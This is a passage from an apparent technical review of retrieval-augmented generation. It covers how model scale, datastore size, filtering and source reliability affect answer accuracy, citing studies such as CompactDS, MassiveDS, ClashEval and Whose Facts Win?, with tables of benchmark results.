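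Most of the gain from retrieval came from documents that the model had already seen. The smallest model scored 48.7% on MMLU without retrieval, 58.6% when it could search only the exact text it had trained on, and 60.6% when it could search everything. It had evidently failed to learn a lot of the useful information in its pretraining data, as we would expect given how hard rare facts are to learn.

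The effect on obscure facts was much larger. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 1.5% of SimpleQA questions without retrieval, 65.7% with it, and 74.0% when a reranker sorted the documents. Lin and colleagues measured 7.3% for the same model without retrieval, so the baseline depends on how researchers run the test, but both baselines are far below the scores with retrieval. WikiExpert, Lin and colleagues' model of the same size, reached 23.5%. However, SimpleQA suits retrieval unusually well, because Wikipedia contains more than 70% of the answers and the datastore included Wikipedia.

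Retrieval could also have raised scores by finding the test questions themselves. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of the MMLU questions and 32.0% of the questions from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in the open datasets. They discarded every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question or 26 tokens with a MATH-500 question. Removing these documents barely changed the gain on MMLU and reduced the gain on MATH-500, though retrieval still helped there. They did not run the check on SimpleQA, where a good document is supposed to contain the answer, so copied questions could account for some of that result.

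### A scaling law that includes retrieval

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, worked with smaller models so that they could test many more combinations. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens from DCLM, and gave them datastores of up to 20 billion tokens. In the main experiments, the datastore held DCLM pages that the model had not trained on. They then fitted one formula to the results on each of nine benchmarks:

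L = A·n^(−α) + B·d^(−β) + L₀ − C·n^(−δ)·(s/10)^(−ζ)·log(1 + η·r)

L is the perplexity of the correct answer, which is low when the model assigns that answer a high probability. The model has n billion parameters and trained on d billion tokens, or s tokens per parameter. The datastore has r billion tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated separately for each benchmark.

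| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A·n^(−α) | The part of the error that shrinks as the model grows |
| B·d^(−β) | The part that shrinks with more training text |
| L₀ | The error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited training |
| C | The overall size of the benefit from retrieval |
| n^(−δ) | How the benefit changes with model size; if δ is positive, small models gain more |
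| (s/10)^(−ζ) | How it changes with training; if ζ is positive, lightly trained models gain more |
| log(1 + η·r) | How it grows with the datastore; it is zero when there is no datastore |

For SimpleQA, δ is 0.814 and ζ is 0.388. With the same datastore and the same training per parameter, a model a tenth of the size would therefore gain 6.5 times as much from retrieval. Training a model on ten times as many tokens would cut its gain from retrieval to 41% of what it was. Both constants were positive on seven of the nine benchmarks. On results not used to fit it, the formula had an average error of 6.3%, compared with 7.0% for a simpler version that gave every model the same gain.

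Singh and colleagues found that small datastores provided most of the benefit of retrieval. With one datastore token per parameter, models achieved a median of 91% of the largest observed gain, and expanding the datastore to as many as 20 tokens per parameter added little.

For models with 728 million parameters or more, the team also built datastores from the text each model had trained on. These gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of unseen text, in line with Fang and colleagues' smallest model, which kept about 83% of its gain. Unseen text helped most when the model had little training. However, the unseen text was other pages from the same web collection, not reports of later events. Neither experiment is evidence that a datastore of old training text could supply the AI Act's new start date.

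The formula also gives the number of training tokens that each datastore token replaces. On Natural Questions, that number was 0.23 for models trained on about one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten tokens per parameter and 13.6 at a hundred. It rises because further training helps less and less, so matching even a small gain from retrieval takes many more training tokens. Developers now train small models far beyond that range, such as phi-3-mini, which had nearly 900 training tokens per parameter.

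Retrieval adds compute to every question, and in this set-up the five retrieved passages could fill the model's whole input. For the models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, searching and reading for a million questions took about 2% as much compute as training the model. At that rate, retrieval would use as much compute as training after about 50 million questions.

### Why likelihood and accuracy disagree

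The pattern reversed when Singh and colleagues measured the share of wrong answers instead of perplexity. Larger and more heavily trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval on all six multiple-choice tests with usable results. On ARC-Easy's school science questions, training on ten times as many tokens per parameter would reduce retrieval's improvement in perplexity by about a fifth but roughly triple its improvement in accuracy.

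The two measures differ because perplexity depends only on the probability of the correct answer, while accuracy depends on whether that answer is more probable than the alternatives. A passage on the right subject can make several options more probable. The following figures are invented.

| Model | Probability of correct answer | Probability of best wrong answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no retrieval | 0.1% | 0.6% | Wrong |
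| Small, with retrieval | 1% | 2% | Wrong |
| Large, no retrieval | 20% | 22% | Wrong |
| Large, with retrieval | 30% | 24% | Right |

Retrieval makes the correct answer ten times as probable for the small model and one and a half times as probable for the large one, but only the large model changes its choice. To find where this reversal in which model gains more began, Singh and colleagues used a third measure, which compares the probabilities of all the options without forcing a choice. On five of the six tests, it agreed with accuracy about which models gained more. The reversal therefore comes from comparing the correct answer with the wrong ones, not from the final step of choosing an answer. The accuracy results matter more to someone who relies on a model's answers.

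### Does a larger datastore keep helping?

Shao and colleagues report improvement "without obvious saturation" as the datastore grows to 1.4 trillion tokens, while Singh and colleagues find 91% of the benefit at one datastore token per model parameter. The two studies barely overlap in scale, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The smallest datastore Shao and colleagues tested was 1% of MassiveDS, or about 14 billion tokens, and the largest Singh and colleagues tested was 20 billion. With all of MassiveDS, Llama-2 7B could search about 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the highest ratio Singh and colleagues tried.

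How the results look also depends on the scale of the graph's horizontal axis. In Singh and colleagues' formula, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the datastore's size, so every doubling adds the same amount. With their fitted value of η, each doubling after the first billion tokens adds about 5% of the benefit of the first billion. On a logarithmic axis, as in Shao and colleagues' charts, this formula gives a straight line that never flattens. On an ordinary axis, the same curve rises steeply and then gently. Going from one billion tokens to 1.4 trillion takes about ten and a half doublings, which would add about half the benefit of the first billion. That figure is uncertain because it is a long extrapolation and the data did not determine η precisely.

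The tasks and measures differ too. Shao and colleagues saw their clearest gains in the share of trivia questions and search queries that models answered correctly. For these questions, the datastore has to contain the particular fact, and a larger datastore is more likely to contain it. The 91% figure describes perplexity across nine tests, including common-sense questions, where a passage may help without stating the answer. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, the small models' accuracy hardly changed, so Singh and colleagues could not fit their formula to it.

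In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested cases between these extremes. They divided 264 million web pages into 12 equal parts and added them one at a time to the collection used for retrieval, testing Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The first part let the models answer 16% to 21% of the Natural Questions items they had previously got wrong, and the second added only 3% to 4%. On TriviaQA, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% with one part, 69.4% with five and 70.8% with all twelve. Beyond about five parts, the gains were too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

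Ning and colleagues also counted how often the retrieved passages contained the answer. They did so more often as the datastore grew, while the models' success at using such passages stayed about the same. A larger datastore therefore helps mainly by containing more answers, and the benefit should fade once it covers most of what people ask. It presumably covers popular subjects early, but another hundred billion tokens may still help with obscure facts.

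### Which models make good use of retrieved text?

The accuracy results suggest that saving money by training models less and giving them larger datastores would often be a mistake. Better-trained models gained more from retrieval in Singh and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, and OLMo gained on exam questions where Pythia did not. The OLMo comparison shows that more spending on pretraining can increase how much a model benefits from a datastore. It can't isolate the effect of text quality, because OLMo had both more training text and better text.

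Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reports much worse results for small models. Even with a passage containing the answer, a model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly answered only 10.0% of the questions it could not answer from memory, and a model with 7 billion answered 14.6%. With such a passage, the larger model also gave wrong answers to 42% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

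These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Pandey selected passages that contained the words of the answer, so a passage could match by chance without supporting the answer. The collection held only about 2% of Wikipedia but had a match for 76% of the questions, which suggests that many matches were accidental. Strict scoring also rejected some correct answers because of their wording. Counting these would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. All the models in this experiment ran with weights compressed to four bits.

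Pandey's separate test of Llama 3.1 8B is more informative because it used uncompressed weights and ordinary searches. It suggests that poor retrieval can make a small model less accurate than no retrieval. With the best search method, the model's score on Natural Questions fell from 24.0% to 17.5%, whereas retrieval greatly improved the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family in Fang and colleagues' SimpleQA test. The retrieved documents probably explain the difference. Across Pandey's full set of questions, the best five passages included the answer only 16% of the time, and the default prompt told the model to answer from them.

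Larger models don't always benefit more from retrieval. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, retrieval added 11.9 points to the smallest model's MMLU score and 5.5 to the largest's. Ning and colleagues found that models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were the best at using passages to answer questions they couldn't answer from memory, ahead of the one with 14 billion. That comparison may be unfair to the largest model, because the questions it can't answer from memory are likely to be harder. Together, the studies suggest that moderately sized, well-trained models gain the most from retrieval, because very small models often can't use what they retrieve and very large ones already know more of it.

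### Moving facts out of the weights

A more radical approach is to train the model not to memorise facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) did this by moving facts about people, places and other named things from the training text into a database. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to facts of any form.

A small model first marked the factual phrases in the training text, such as dates and names. During pretraining, the main model learned to predict the surrounding words and to produce a special marker where a fact should go, but it was not trained to predict the fact itself. When the finished model produces the marker, software uses the numbers the model has computed at that point to find the closest match in a store of facts. It inserts the stored phrase, and the model continues writing.

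| Model (360 million parameters) | SimpleQA Verified | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the same text | 1.3% | 18.6% |
| Co-LMLM with its store of facts | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Co-LMLM with the store switched off | 0.5% | 9.2% |

With the store, the model's score on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, was close to GPT-4o mini's published score. Its general language skills were similar to those of the ordinary model, so keeping facts out of the weights seems to have done little harm. With the store switched off, it recalled less than the ordinary model. On a test of obscure facts, most of its mistakes came from fetching the wrong entry and few from misusing the right one.

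Each entry in the store links to the document it came from, and an operator can correct or delete it without retraining. But the model's answers depend heavily on the store by design, so an error there would pass straight into them. Feldman and colleagues have tested the method only on very small models. They found that ordinary retrieval added a further benefit, so the two methods can work together.

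### What these studies leave open

The largest model in the three scaling studies had 77.8 billion parameters, and the scaling law is based on models with no more than 3 billion. These results don't show how much the strongest current models gain from retrieval on questions of this kind.

Each team also kept its search method fixed to isolate the effect of scale, but the best method may depend on scale. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared search methods on company collections of 1,144 to 511,959 documents and found that their ranking changed as the collection grew. BM25, a standard keyword search, performed best at the larger sizes. Better search would probably increase the gains. When Shao and colleagues used the known answers to reorder passages, scores rose well above those from a real reranker. Singh and colleagues also found that results on factual questions improved when they put the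 correct answer into the search query. No real system can do either, but the results show how much useful text the searches missed.

The benchmarks compare the final answer with a reference answer and don't measure whether a source deserves trust, so a correct guess in a forum post counts as much as the same statement in an official record. Most of their questions also have settled answers, whereas for a fact that changed recently, such as the AI Act's start date, a larger datastore might contain more out-of-date guides. The scaling studies compared some document collections by how much their text raised scores, but did not rate how reliable the sources were.

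## Does a cleaner document collection produce better answers?

A larger datastore helps mainly because it is more likely to contain the answer. But most web pages don't answer any question that people will ask, so a builder might be able to discard the weaker ones and lose very little. The smaller collection would take less compute to search and would contain fewer bad passages.

### Cutting the web to a fifth of its size

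Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, using a datastore called CompactDS. Its web text began as 894 billion words from Common Crawl. They took two collections that other teams had already filtered, C4 and the DCLM selection, and filtered the DCLM pages again with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, keeping only those that scored at least 4 out of 5 for educational value. Penedo and colleagues had chosen a less strict threshold of 3 for pretraining. This left 172 billion words, or 19% of the original. Adding 11 smaller sources, including Wikipedia, research papers, mathematics, forums and educational text from digitised PDFs, brought the total to 380 billion words.

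The collection contains 1.9 billion passages, and the numbers that represent them would fill about 5.4 terabytes of memory. Lyu and colleagues instead stored compressed approximations that take up 456 gigabytes. The system uses these to find 1,000 candidate passages, and a stronger embedding model then picks the ten that best match the question.

Earlier studies had found that retrieval barely improved answers to exam questions that require reasoning, and sometimes made them worse. Lyu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of such questions without retrieval, with Google Search, and with CompactDS.

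| Test | No retrieval | Google Search | CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9% | 70.5% | 75.3% |
| MMLU Pro (harder, with ten options) | 39.8% | 42.8% | 53.1% |
| AGI Eval (entrance exams) | 56.2% | 59.7% | 58.9% |
| MATH | 46.9% | 51.4% | 55.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.9% | 31.9% | 32.4% |
| Average | 48.3% | 51.3% | 55.1% |

The gains reported by Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2026) differ between versions of their paper. The relative gain on GPQA rose from 14% in the earlier version to 26% in the conference version, while the relative gain on MATH fell from 19% to 14%. The gains on MMLU and MMLU Pro hardly changed.

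CompactDS also did slightly better than MassiveDS, the datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens that Shao and colleagues built. The same Llama model averaged about 73.6% across MMLU's 57 subjects with MassiveDS and 75.3% with CompactDS, which needed about 4% as much memory. But most of that reduction came from compression, without which CompactDS would need a little under half as much memory as MassiveDS.

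The difference in accuracy is hard to attribute to the filter. CompactDS contains educational text that MassiveDS lacks, and this text was the most useful single source for MMLU. The difference is also small enough to depend on settings. When the model read three passages instead of ten, its score with CompactDS was also 73.6%. It is safer to conclude that Lyu and colleagues could discard four fifths of the web text without a visible loss of accuracy.

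Lyu and colleagues write that filters designed for pretraining "generally help" a datastore, but they report no scores for the same web text with and without the filters. Shao and colleagues compared results with and without much simpler filters, which checked a page's length, its language and whether it contained any letters or digits. These filters had little effect, probably because the web collections in MassiveDS had already been through similar checks.

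Two other kinds of cleaning helped more. Removing near-copies kept scores on Natural Questions from levelling off as the datastore grew. Removing passages of fewer than 13 words also raised scores considerably, because the search ranked fragments highly when they repeated words from the question. For a question about when the Eagles last won the Super Bowl, the top result was "Eagles won the Super Bowl." For one about who developed the concept of total quality management, it was "Introducing total quality management." Such fragments are useless as evidence, even when they are true and well written, and a larger collection contains more of them.

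### Is it better to have many sources or a few good ones?

Lyu and colleagues also measured what each source contributed, first by searching it alone and then by removing it from the full collection. They used three passages and only the first stage of the search, so the scores are lower than those above.

| Source | Average with only this source | Average with everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Educational text | 51.3% | 51.5% |
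| Mathematics | 50.7% | 51.0% |
| Filtered web pages | 50.0% | 51.8% |
| Research papers (peS2o) | 49.4% | 53.0% |
| Wikipedia (2018 edition) | 49.0% | 52.2% |
| Reddit | 49.0% | 52.1% |
| PubMed | 48.4% | 52.1% |

The average score was 48.3% without retrieval and 52.2% with all 12 sources, higher than with any single source. (The paper's main table gives 51.6% for mathematics, but that figure comes from an uncompressed index.) Wikipedia, the usual datastore in retrieval research, added less than a percentage point on its own, no more than Reddit. These exams mostly require worked reasoning, which encyclopedia articles seldom contain. Wikipedia is far more useful for questions of fact. In Shao and colleagues' tests of Llama-2 7B, the same 2018 edition raised the TriviaQA score from 64.1% to 72.6%.

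The second column is weaker evidence for breadth than Lyu and colleagues suggest. Removing mathematics or educational text clearly lowered the average, but removing most other sources changed it by a tenth of a point or less. One reason is that the sources overlap. CompactDS contains two editions of Wikipedia, for example, so removing one tests very little. Removing the peS2o research papers even raised the average, mainly because of GPQA, where the biology score rose by five points, or only about four questions.

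In a preliminary experiment, Lyu and colleagues removed four of the least useful sources together: arXiv papers, books, code and Reddit. The GPQA score fell by 1.8%. This is their best evidence that weak sources matter, but GPQA has 448 questions, so the drop amounts to eight questions at most.

MassiveDS makes a better case for breadth. Shao and colleagues compared it with nine datastores that each held a single source.

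| Test (Llama-2 7B) | Best single source | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% (Wikipedia) | 77.0% |
| Natural Questions | 34.6% (Wikipedia) | 34.6% |
| MMLU | 48.3% (Wikipedia or books) | 49.3% |
| MedQA | 39.8% (books) | 39.4% |

The 2018 edition of Wikipedia is the ideal datastore for Natural Questions, since the people who wrote the reference answers worked from it. The tie on that test shows that mixing in more than a trillion tokens of other text did no harm, because the search still retrieved heavily from Wikipedia when the question called for it. For medical questions, it retrieved more often from research papers. The best source would also have been hard to guess in advance, since a collection of general books did better on the medical exam than PubMed did.

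### Why did CompactDS beat Google?

CompactDS, a fixed collection of 639 million documents, competed well with Google, which covers the whole web, partly because of how Lyu and colleagues used Google. They submitted each exam question as the search query and took ten results, many of which their software could not open. They then deleted every paragraph that shared a run of 13 words with the question, in case the page had copied the exam. For CompactDS, they used a looser rule that removed only paragraphs that closely resembled a question overall. The strict rule lowered Google's scores by up to 3.6 points, but even without it, Google's score on MMLU Pro was only 46.4%.

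Another experiment suggests that the ten pages often contained too little useful text. To find the upper limit for each search, Lyu and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the three most helpful passages from its results. The model then scored 63.1% on MMLU Pro with CompactDS and 48.2% with Google.

With QwQ 32B, a stronger reasoning model, CompactDS lost its advantage over Google. The model scored 63.1% with either source on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions, compared with 58.1% without retrieval. On MATH-500, Google was slightly ahead, at 94.0% to 93.2%. Google also found material that CompactDS lacked, such as lecture notes and problem-set solutions in PDF form. Adding Google's results to those from CompactDS raised Llama's scores on three tests, but by less than a point each.

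Nobody checked the documents in CompactDS for accuracy, and they include Reddit threads as well as research papers, so this comparison did not test vetted documents against the open web.

### Good training text and good reference text

Fang and colleagues used DCLM and FineWeb-Edu to test whether the better collection for pretraining is also the better one to search, as it would be if quality were a single property of text. They took the pretraining scores from Su and colleagues, who had trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens from each collection. For the retrieval scores, they had Llama 3.1 8B search each collection.

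| MMLU score when | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| a model is pretrained on the collection | 53.4% | 42.9% |
| Llama searches the collection | 74.5% | 75.2% |
| Llama searches it with a reranker | 76.4% | 76.6% |

Llama scored 71.6% without retrieval, so both collections improved its score by about the same amount. DCLM's lead of more than ten points in pretraining disappeared when the collections were used for retrieval. FineWeb-Edu matched DCLM with about a quarter as much text, 198 billion tokens to 765 billion.

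However, *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small model from Hugging Face, reports the opposite order on MMLU after pretraining on each collection for 350 billion tokens. Su and colleagues trained on nearly three times as many tokens, which would have meant about five passes over FineWeb-Edu's distinct text. Fang and colleagues doubt that repetition explains the gap. Whatever the cause, the choice between these collections can matter a great deal for training, though it hardly mattered for retrieval.

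A likely reason is that pretraining depends on the whole collection, while an answer that uses search may depend on one passage. How well a model learns a fact depends on how often the fact appears, how varied the wording is and what else competes for the model's capacity. A search needs only one page that covers the point, and two large collections will often both have one, even when their filters select very different pages.

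### Lost tables and missing pages

Content can also be lost when a page is converted to plain text. Fang and colleagues noticed that the public versions of Wikipedia often leave out bullet points, tables and the summary boxes beside articles. The kind of detail needed to answer SimpleQA questions, such as a by-election result, may appear only in a table. The researchers therefore made their own version, using a simple program to strip scripts, links and images from each page and a small language model to turn the rest into structured text. They then had Llama 3.1 8B answer SimpleQA questions using each version.

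| Datastore | SimpleQA |
|---|---|
| Public version of Wikipedia, November 2023 | 55.4% |
| Another public version, June 2025 | 59.1% |
| Fang and colleagues' version, June 2025 | 69.0% |
| Their version and all their other training collections | 73.7% |
| Their version and the other pages that SimpleQA's writers cited | 85.2% |

The second and third rows use Wikipedia from the same month, so better extraction probably accounts for most of the ten points between them. More than a trillion tokens of other text added less than five points. The cited pages added 16, and Common Crawl contained only a small fraction of them, so even an enormous, well-filtered collection can lack pages needed to answer a question. The 85.2% result is a ceiling, not a realistic target, because no builder could know in advance which pages a test's writers had used.

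These are some of the largest effects of changing a datastore's contents in this research, and neither involved judging the quality of pages. The facts lost from Wikipedia, for example, were in a source the builder had already chosen.

### Irrelevant text and wrong text

A search can also return documents that don't help, and some do more damage than others. Suppose the company from the earlier example asks when the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to it. A page about fishing quotas is irrelevant, and most models will ignore it. A page about the Act that gives no dates is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. A guide from 2025 answers the question clearly, but its answer is out of date.

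*The Distracting Effect* (2025) recounts a 2024 finding that random passages did not lower the quality of answers, while "distracting" ones, which look relevant but don't contain the answer, did. *MUDDLE* (2026) cites *The Power of Noise*, a 2024 paper by Cuconasu and colleagues, for the result that some off-topic documents can even help. Filling a datastore with junk on that basis would still be a mistake. The distracting passages do the most harm, and a search system is most likely to return them because it selects text that resembles the question.

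This helps to explain why accuracy on SimpleQA fell only slightly when Fang and colleagues added DCLM's web pages to a datastore that already held Wikipedia and the cited pages. Most of the added text had nothing to do with the questions, and few web pages make false claims about topics like a 1906 by-election. Accuracy could fall more on questions about a recently amended law, which more pages may get wrong.

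Newer experiments are designed to separate the effects of false and irrelevant text. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a small model, Mistral-7B, to write passages that looked "realistic and authoritative" but gave a plausible wrong answer. It mixed five of these with up to five genuine passages for each question. In a second version, the five extra passages came from other questions. Both versions add the same number of passages, so comparing them shows how much harm comes from false passages and how much from irrelevant ones. *MUDDLE* makes a similar comparison with whole documents, including their images, and hides the one relevant document among others that resemble it.

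The studies of CompactDS, MassiveDS and Fang and colleagues' collections, by contrast, judged documents only by whether they raised test scores. One GPQA question concerns hydrogen atoms in the atmosphere of the star Sirius. The first stage of CompactDS's search found a textbook problem about the wrong star in the Sirius system. The second stage found a forum thread in which a student admits to not knowing how to solve a similar problem, guesses wrongly, and gets the right formula from another user. The thread was more useful for this question, although it was not an authoritative source.

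None of these studies scored documents for truth. Lyu and colleagues came closest with an optional reranker, which raised CompactDS's average from 55.1% to 56.0%. Its instructions were to give the highest scores only to passages that were relevant, thorough and accurate. But the reranker was the same Llama model that answered the questions, and it could check passages only against what it had learned in training. If it had learned the AI Act's old start date, the 2025 guide would look accurate. The guide could also pass every filter described here, since it is long enough, in the right language and probably educational.

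## Can a model tell reliable sources from unreliable ones?

When the model writing the answer receives an outdated guide to the AI Act, it must choose between the guide and its own memory, or between the guide and another document that contradicts it. Models often choose badly without help, and researchers have tried to help them at several points in the system.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

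The leading models of 2024 often gave up a right answer after reading a wrong one. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contained the answer. They changed the answer in the passage, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and compared each model's answers with and without the altered passage.

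| Model | Memory right, passage wrong: kept its answer | Memory right, passage wrong: took the passage's answer | Memory wrong, passage right: took the passage's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

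Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct passages equally often, but GPT-4o was almost twice as likely to adopt a wrong one. A model can evidently resist bad documents without ignoring good ones. The models copied passages partly because the standard prompt instructed them to do so. GPT-4 followed passages less often when a looser prompt allowed it to use its judgement.

Models were less likely to accept absurd errors than plausible ones. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The reference page gave 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. When the passage gave 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when the passage gave 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again. The AI Act's old start date is only 16 months from the new one, so it is the kind of error that models tend to accept.

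Models also switched less often the more probable their own answer was before they saw the passage. In the steepest case, a rise of ten percentage points in that probability made switching 4.5 points less likely. Wu and colleagues used this to build a simple correction. They had the model answer with and without the passage, ranked each answer's probability against others of the same kind, and kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also kept wrong answers more often when the passage was right (8.5%, up from 2.1%). This makes the correction a poor choice for questions about a law that has just changed, since a model may give the old date a very high probability.

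### When documents contradict each other

A search usually returns several documents, which may disagree. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave then-current models pairs of real web passages that supported opposite answers to a contested question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They measured how often the model's answer agreed with each passage. They then edited the passages and compared the effect of each edit with the effect of adding a harmless sentence, "Thanks for reading!"

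Adding scientific references to a passage or rewriting it in a more objective tone made no difference or made it less likely to win. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question made it substantially more likely to win. Passages that resembled the question more closely also won more often for most of the models, but not for GPT-4. Wan and colleagues removed the web addresses and dates, so these results concern the text of a page and don't show whether a model would trust one publisher over another.

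In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how source information affects the answers of 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They invented people, buildings and companies so that the models could not rely on memory. Each model saw two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth, and had to pick an answer. The researchers first showed the tables without sources, then attributed each table to an invented source. For example, if a model gave the first table's answer a probability of 50% without sources and 70% when that table was attributed to a government registry, its preference for the registry was 20 percentage points.

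The models largely agreed in favouring government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when they had the option, even though nothing in the unattributed tables showed which answer was correct.

Repetition overturned this order. In a further test, a government source contradicted one or two social media users.

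| How the users' claim appeared | Average shift from the original preference | Claim that the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points | The users' |
| One table, naming both users | 6.2 points | The government's |
| Two copies of one user's table | 30.0 points | The users' |

Adding a second source had little effect on the models when the table appeared only once, but pasting in the same source twice had a large effect. The models responded much more to repeated text than to corroboration. This fits Thomas Germain's explanation that his invented hot-dog title survived a rival's challenge because more pages repeated it.

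Telling the models to assess each source and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. In a comparison between a government source and no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the preference for the government source without repetition fell from 29.6 to 21.5. They acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have solved the problem in their simple set-up. On the web, copies are worded differently, and deleting every page that agrees with another would also remove honest corroboration.

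These models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and they are well behind the best models of late 2026. The experiment also left out publication dates. Still, it suggests that models have learned a reasonable ordering of sources, but one too weak to rely on.

Asking a model to judge its sources does not dependably make its answers more reliable. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models in *Whose Facts Win?* rated one source as more credible but favoured the other when the two conflicted. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a small trial in which a model judged the trustworthiness of its documents before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods. The score of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

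### Ranking by source as well as relevance

A builder can instead act earlier and give each source a reliability score that affects its place in the search results. Suppose our company asks when the high-risk rules will apply to it. Document A, an anonymous blog post with the old date, has a similarity to the question of 0.82 and a reliability of 0.2. Document B, an official timeline with the new date, has a similarity of 0.76 and a reliability of 0.9. One way to combine the numbers is

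score = (1 − w) × similarity + w × reliability

where w is the weight on reliability. A then scores 0.82 − 0.62w and B scores 0.76 + 0.14w. B overtakes A once 0.76w exceeds 0.06, which happens at a w of about 0.08. A slight preference for reliable sources is enough when two documents are almost equally relevant.

The same formula can also rank a correct document below a wrong one. Document C is a notice from a small trade federation that the system doesn't recognise. It gives the new date and has a similarity to the question of 0.88 and a reliability of 0.35. Document D is a national newspaper's guide from 2025. It gives the old date and has a similarity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.75. Document D ranks above Document C once w exceeds 0.2.

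| Score | A (blog, wrong) | B (official, right) | C (obscure, right) | D (newspaper, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| w = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| w = 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| w = 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Similarity × reliability | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.59 |

Any weight between 0.08 and 0.2 gets both pairs right, but nobody could know that range in advance, and other pairs would need other weights. Multiplying the two numbers, as in the last row, is harsher. Even with a perfect similarity of 1, C would score only 0.35, so it could never rank above D.

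In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested the multiplying version on 120 health documents. They set the reliability values by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government sources down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. (C and D above use their values for unknown sources and established news.) For each of ten questions, the system found the 15 most similar documents, multiplied each similarity by the source's value and kept the top five. The share of relevant documents among those five rose from 48% to 72%.

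That gain is hard to interpret because "relevant" meant on the right topic, and a value based only on the type of source doesn't measure topic. The reliable types must have been on topic more often in this collection, which may not be true elsewhere.

In the more direct test, the researchers wrote ten misleading documents, labelled them as AI-generated or user-generated, and checked whether reranking kept them out. These documents filled 16 of the 50 top places without reranking and 14 with it. The number fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. This is a weak result for a favourable case, since the labels already marked the documents as unreliable. Misleading documents with false, more respectable labels were even harder to keep out. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon call their results exploratory and accept that the method also needs to check what the documents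 say.

They also tried adjusting the values after each question, rewarding source types that had supplied relevant documents. The adjustment affected only types that appeared in the top five. Blogs, user posts and unknown sources never appeared there in that trial, so they kept their low starting values. A source type that starts with a low value may therefore keep it even if its documents are relevant.

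Setting the values by hand is also a problem because the right order depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. An automatic preference for newspapers over individuals would have ranked *Pravda* above Oppenheimer.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

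*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues against labeling sources by reputation, because most websites have no established reputation and a good one doesn't guarantee accuracy. Its method, RA-RAG, estimates each source's reliability from how often it agrees with the others.

1. The system takes a set of factual questions and answers each one separately from each source's documents. A source with nothing relevant abstains.
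2. Every source starts with the same weight. For each question, the answer with the greatest total weight wins.
3. Each source's reliability, r, becomes the share of its answers that match the winning ones.
4. Its weight becomes N × r − 1, where N is the number of sources. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.

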